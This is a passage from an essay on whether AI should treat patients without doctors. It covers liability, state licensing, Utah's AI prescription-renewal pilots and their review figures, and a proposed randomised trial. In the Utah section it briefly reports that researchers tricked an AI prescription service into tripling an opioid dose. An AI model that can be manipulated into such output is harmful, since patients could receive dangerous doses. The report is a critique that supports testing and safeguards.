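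This comparison assumes that AI alone would treat patients better than doctors do, which is the point in dispute. Waymo's cars have driven on public roads, where researchers can count the crashes, and there is no similar record for AI that treats patients alone. Counting doctors' mistakes doesn't show that AI would make fewer. But the doorman argument has a gap too, because a hospital could keep doctors for the conversations and let the AI choose the drug.

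### Who takes the risk

Some doctors would object to that arrangement even if the AI never did worse than they do. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* by two such doctors, Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that someone must still accept the risk of a treatment decision and take responsibility for the result, which AI cannot do however accurate it becomes.

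Better test results cannot answer this argument, because it is not about accuracy. But it combines several concerns that can be separated. A company can take on the financial risk by buying insurance, and it can be made to explain what went wrong. An injured patient may be better off with a claim against a large company than against one doctor. It is harder to replace the doctor's personal stake in the outcome, which comes from knowing the patient and having to face the family afterwards. Researchers could study whether that stake makes doctors more careful or only more defensive.

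Emanuel expects autonomous AI to make mistakes and agrees that nobody has settled who will be responsible for them. He also tells Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human more easily than one caused by a machine. If so, a system could save lives overall and still lose public support after a few well-publicised deaths.

### Licences for machines

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how good autonomous AI will be, but they agree that the law should allow it in some form. In May 2026, three months before the essay, they and a colleague, Bergman, proposed in *JAMA* that the state should license such systems. *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors*, which opposes the idea, quotes their definition of autonomous clinical AI as AI that makes decisions about care, including diagnosis, treatment and triage, "without clinician review of each case".

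A licence would fill a gap in American law. *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that the FDA's exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review does not cover AI that works without a doctor. Medical boards license doctors for a range of work and can restrict or revoke the licence of a doctor who proves unsafe. The same powers would be useful over software that changes with every update. The analogy is imperfect because a fault in a licensed system could affect everyone who uses it on the same day, whereas a bad doctor harms only his or her own patients.

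Payment is another obstacle. epocrates points out that no reimbursement category covers care without a clinician, so a clinic that relied on AI alone might have nobody to bill.

The states are moving in different directions. According to the Los Angeles Times article, New York lawmakers have proposed a bill that compares clinical AI to practising medicine without a licence, and California requires clinics to tell patients when they use AI. Its author, an emergency physician who has joined an AI health company, argues that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care at all. This changes the standard AI must meet, because a system slightly worse than a doctor could still help someone who has run out of medicine and cannot get an appointment. But it could also become a permanent substitute for doctors in poor areas. Wachter has called AI-only care medicine's "economy class", and a doctor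 writing in the Hindustan Times warns India against offering it to people who cannot afford a doctor.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest. Its first pilot, with Doctronic, began around the start of 2026 and covers renewals of 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. A patient answers questions online, and the AI either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The pilot excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The exclusions look wise, since the Los Angeles Times article reports that researchers tricked an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose.

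Under the plan, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI acts alone. A check of that size can detect common mistakes but would probably miss rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous error in one renewal in 1,000, the doctors would have a 78% chance of finding none in the first 250.

In April, the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot, which it had learned about only after the agreement was in place. Officials replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. A month later they released the first results, described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and sent 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 of the 720 renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding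 on the other 65. Doctors thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were unnecessary.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #171*, gives the rate of agreement as 97% rather than 91%, but his figure counts a renewal as correct if at least one of two doctors agreed with it. Neither figure shows whether patients were safe. The doctors judged each case from the information the AI gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. And because a doctor reviewed every recommendation, the results describe supervised AI, which is not the pilot's goal.

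Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a doctor. But according to TechTarget, health law scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's responsibility if an error injures someone. She also warns that once a state has accepted a system, the company may be able to expand what the system does with much less scrutiny.

The pilot has continued despite these objections. In July, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived the requirements and the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October the state had four pilots, with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University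 of Utah Health, had signed on.

In 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, software with more limited autonomy that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician sets the target and the limits, and the software adjusts the dose within them. The federal government has since asked companies to propose AI that would manage heart failure independently, which would be a much larger step.

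### The trial that would decide it

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that the existing comparisons measure the right thing. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he draws on decades of attempts to improve hospitals, which often improved something easy to count, such as whether doctors followed a procedure, without making patients healthier. Ranji thinks diagnosis scores could mislead in the same way. His example is the randomised trial at Penda Health in Kenya, where AI improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not clearly reduce treatment failure.

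Emanuel could use the same trial to support his own position, because the Kenyan clinicians often disregarded sound warnings. The result may mean that better advice does little for patients, or that the clinicians failed to act on good advice. The trial cannot show which explanation is right because no patients received care from the AI alone.

A trial to test whether AI does better alone or with a doctor would randomly assign patients with the same condition to AI alone, to a doctor with the same AI, or to a doctor without it. The best existing evidence, a 2023 trial that the essay cites, had no group in which a doctor worked with the AI. Patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. These patients benefited, but the trial does not show whether a doctor working with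 the same AI would have done better or worse.

High blood pressure would be a good condition for a first trial. It is common, Emanuel and Baker-Butler use it as an example of poor care by doctors, and the outcome is a number that anyone can measure within months. If 60% of patients have their blood pressure under control without the intervention, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. The Kenyan trial was larger than that.

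The details of the trial could easily favour one side. The AI would have to question patients itself, with no nurse to clarify their answers. When it passed a patient to a doctor, the result would still have to count for the AI group, or that group's results would look better because the AI had avoided difficult cases. The doctors would need training and a well-designed tool, since a badly designed partnership would be easy to beat. The researchers should also record side effects, and ask patients at the start what they most want to avoid and later whether their treatment reflected that preference.

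If patients did better with AI alone than with a doctor and AI together, the third premise would hold for that condition, and a rule requiring a doctor's approval would be harming patients. If they did better with both, Wachter and the AMA would be right about that condition, at least for current systems. If the results were the same, the choice would depend on cost, access and preference. AI alone would then make most sense where people wait months for an appointment, and other patients could choose.

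Both sides say they want this kind of evidence. Ranji asks for comparisons in real care, and Khosla, in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, calls for experiments that put AI in control. Emanuel says the main obstacle is the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment, but lawmakers are reluctant to write those rules without results from real patients. Utah has already waived the legal requirements for its pilots, so it could start by randomly assigning some renewals to the AI alone and others to a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation.
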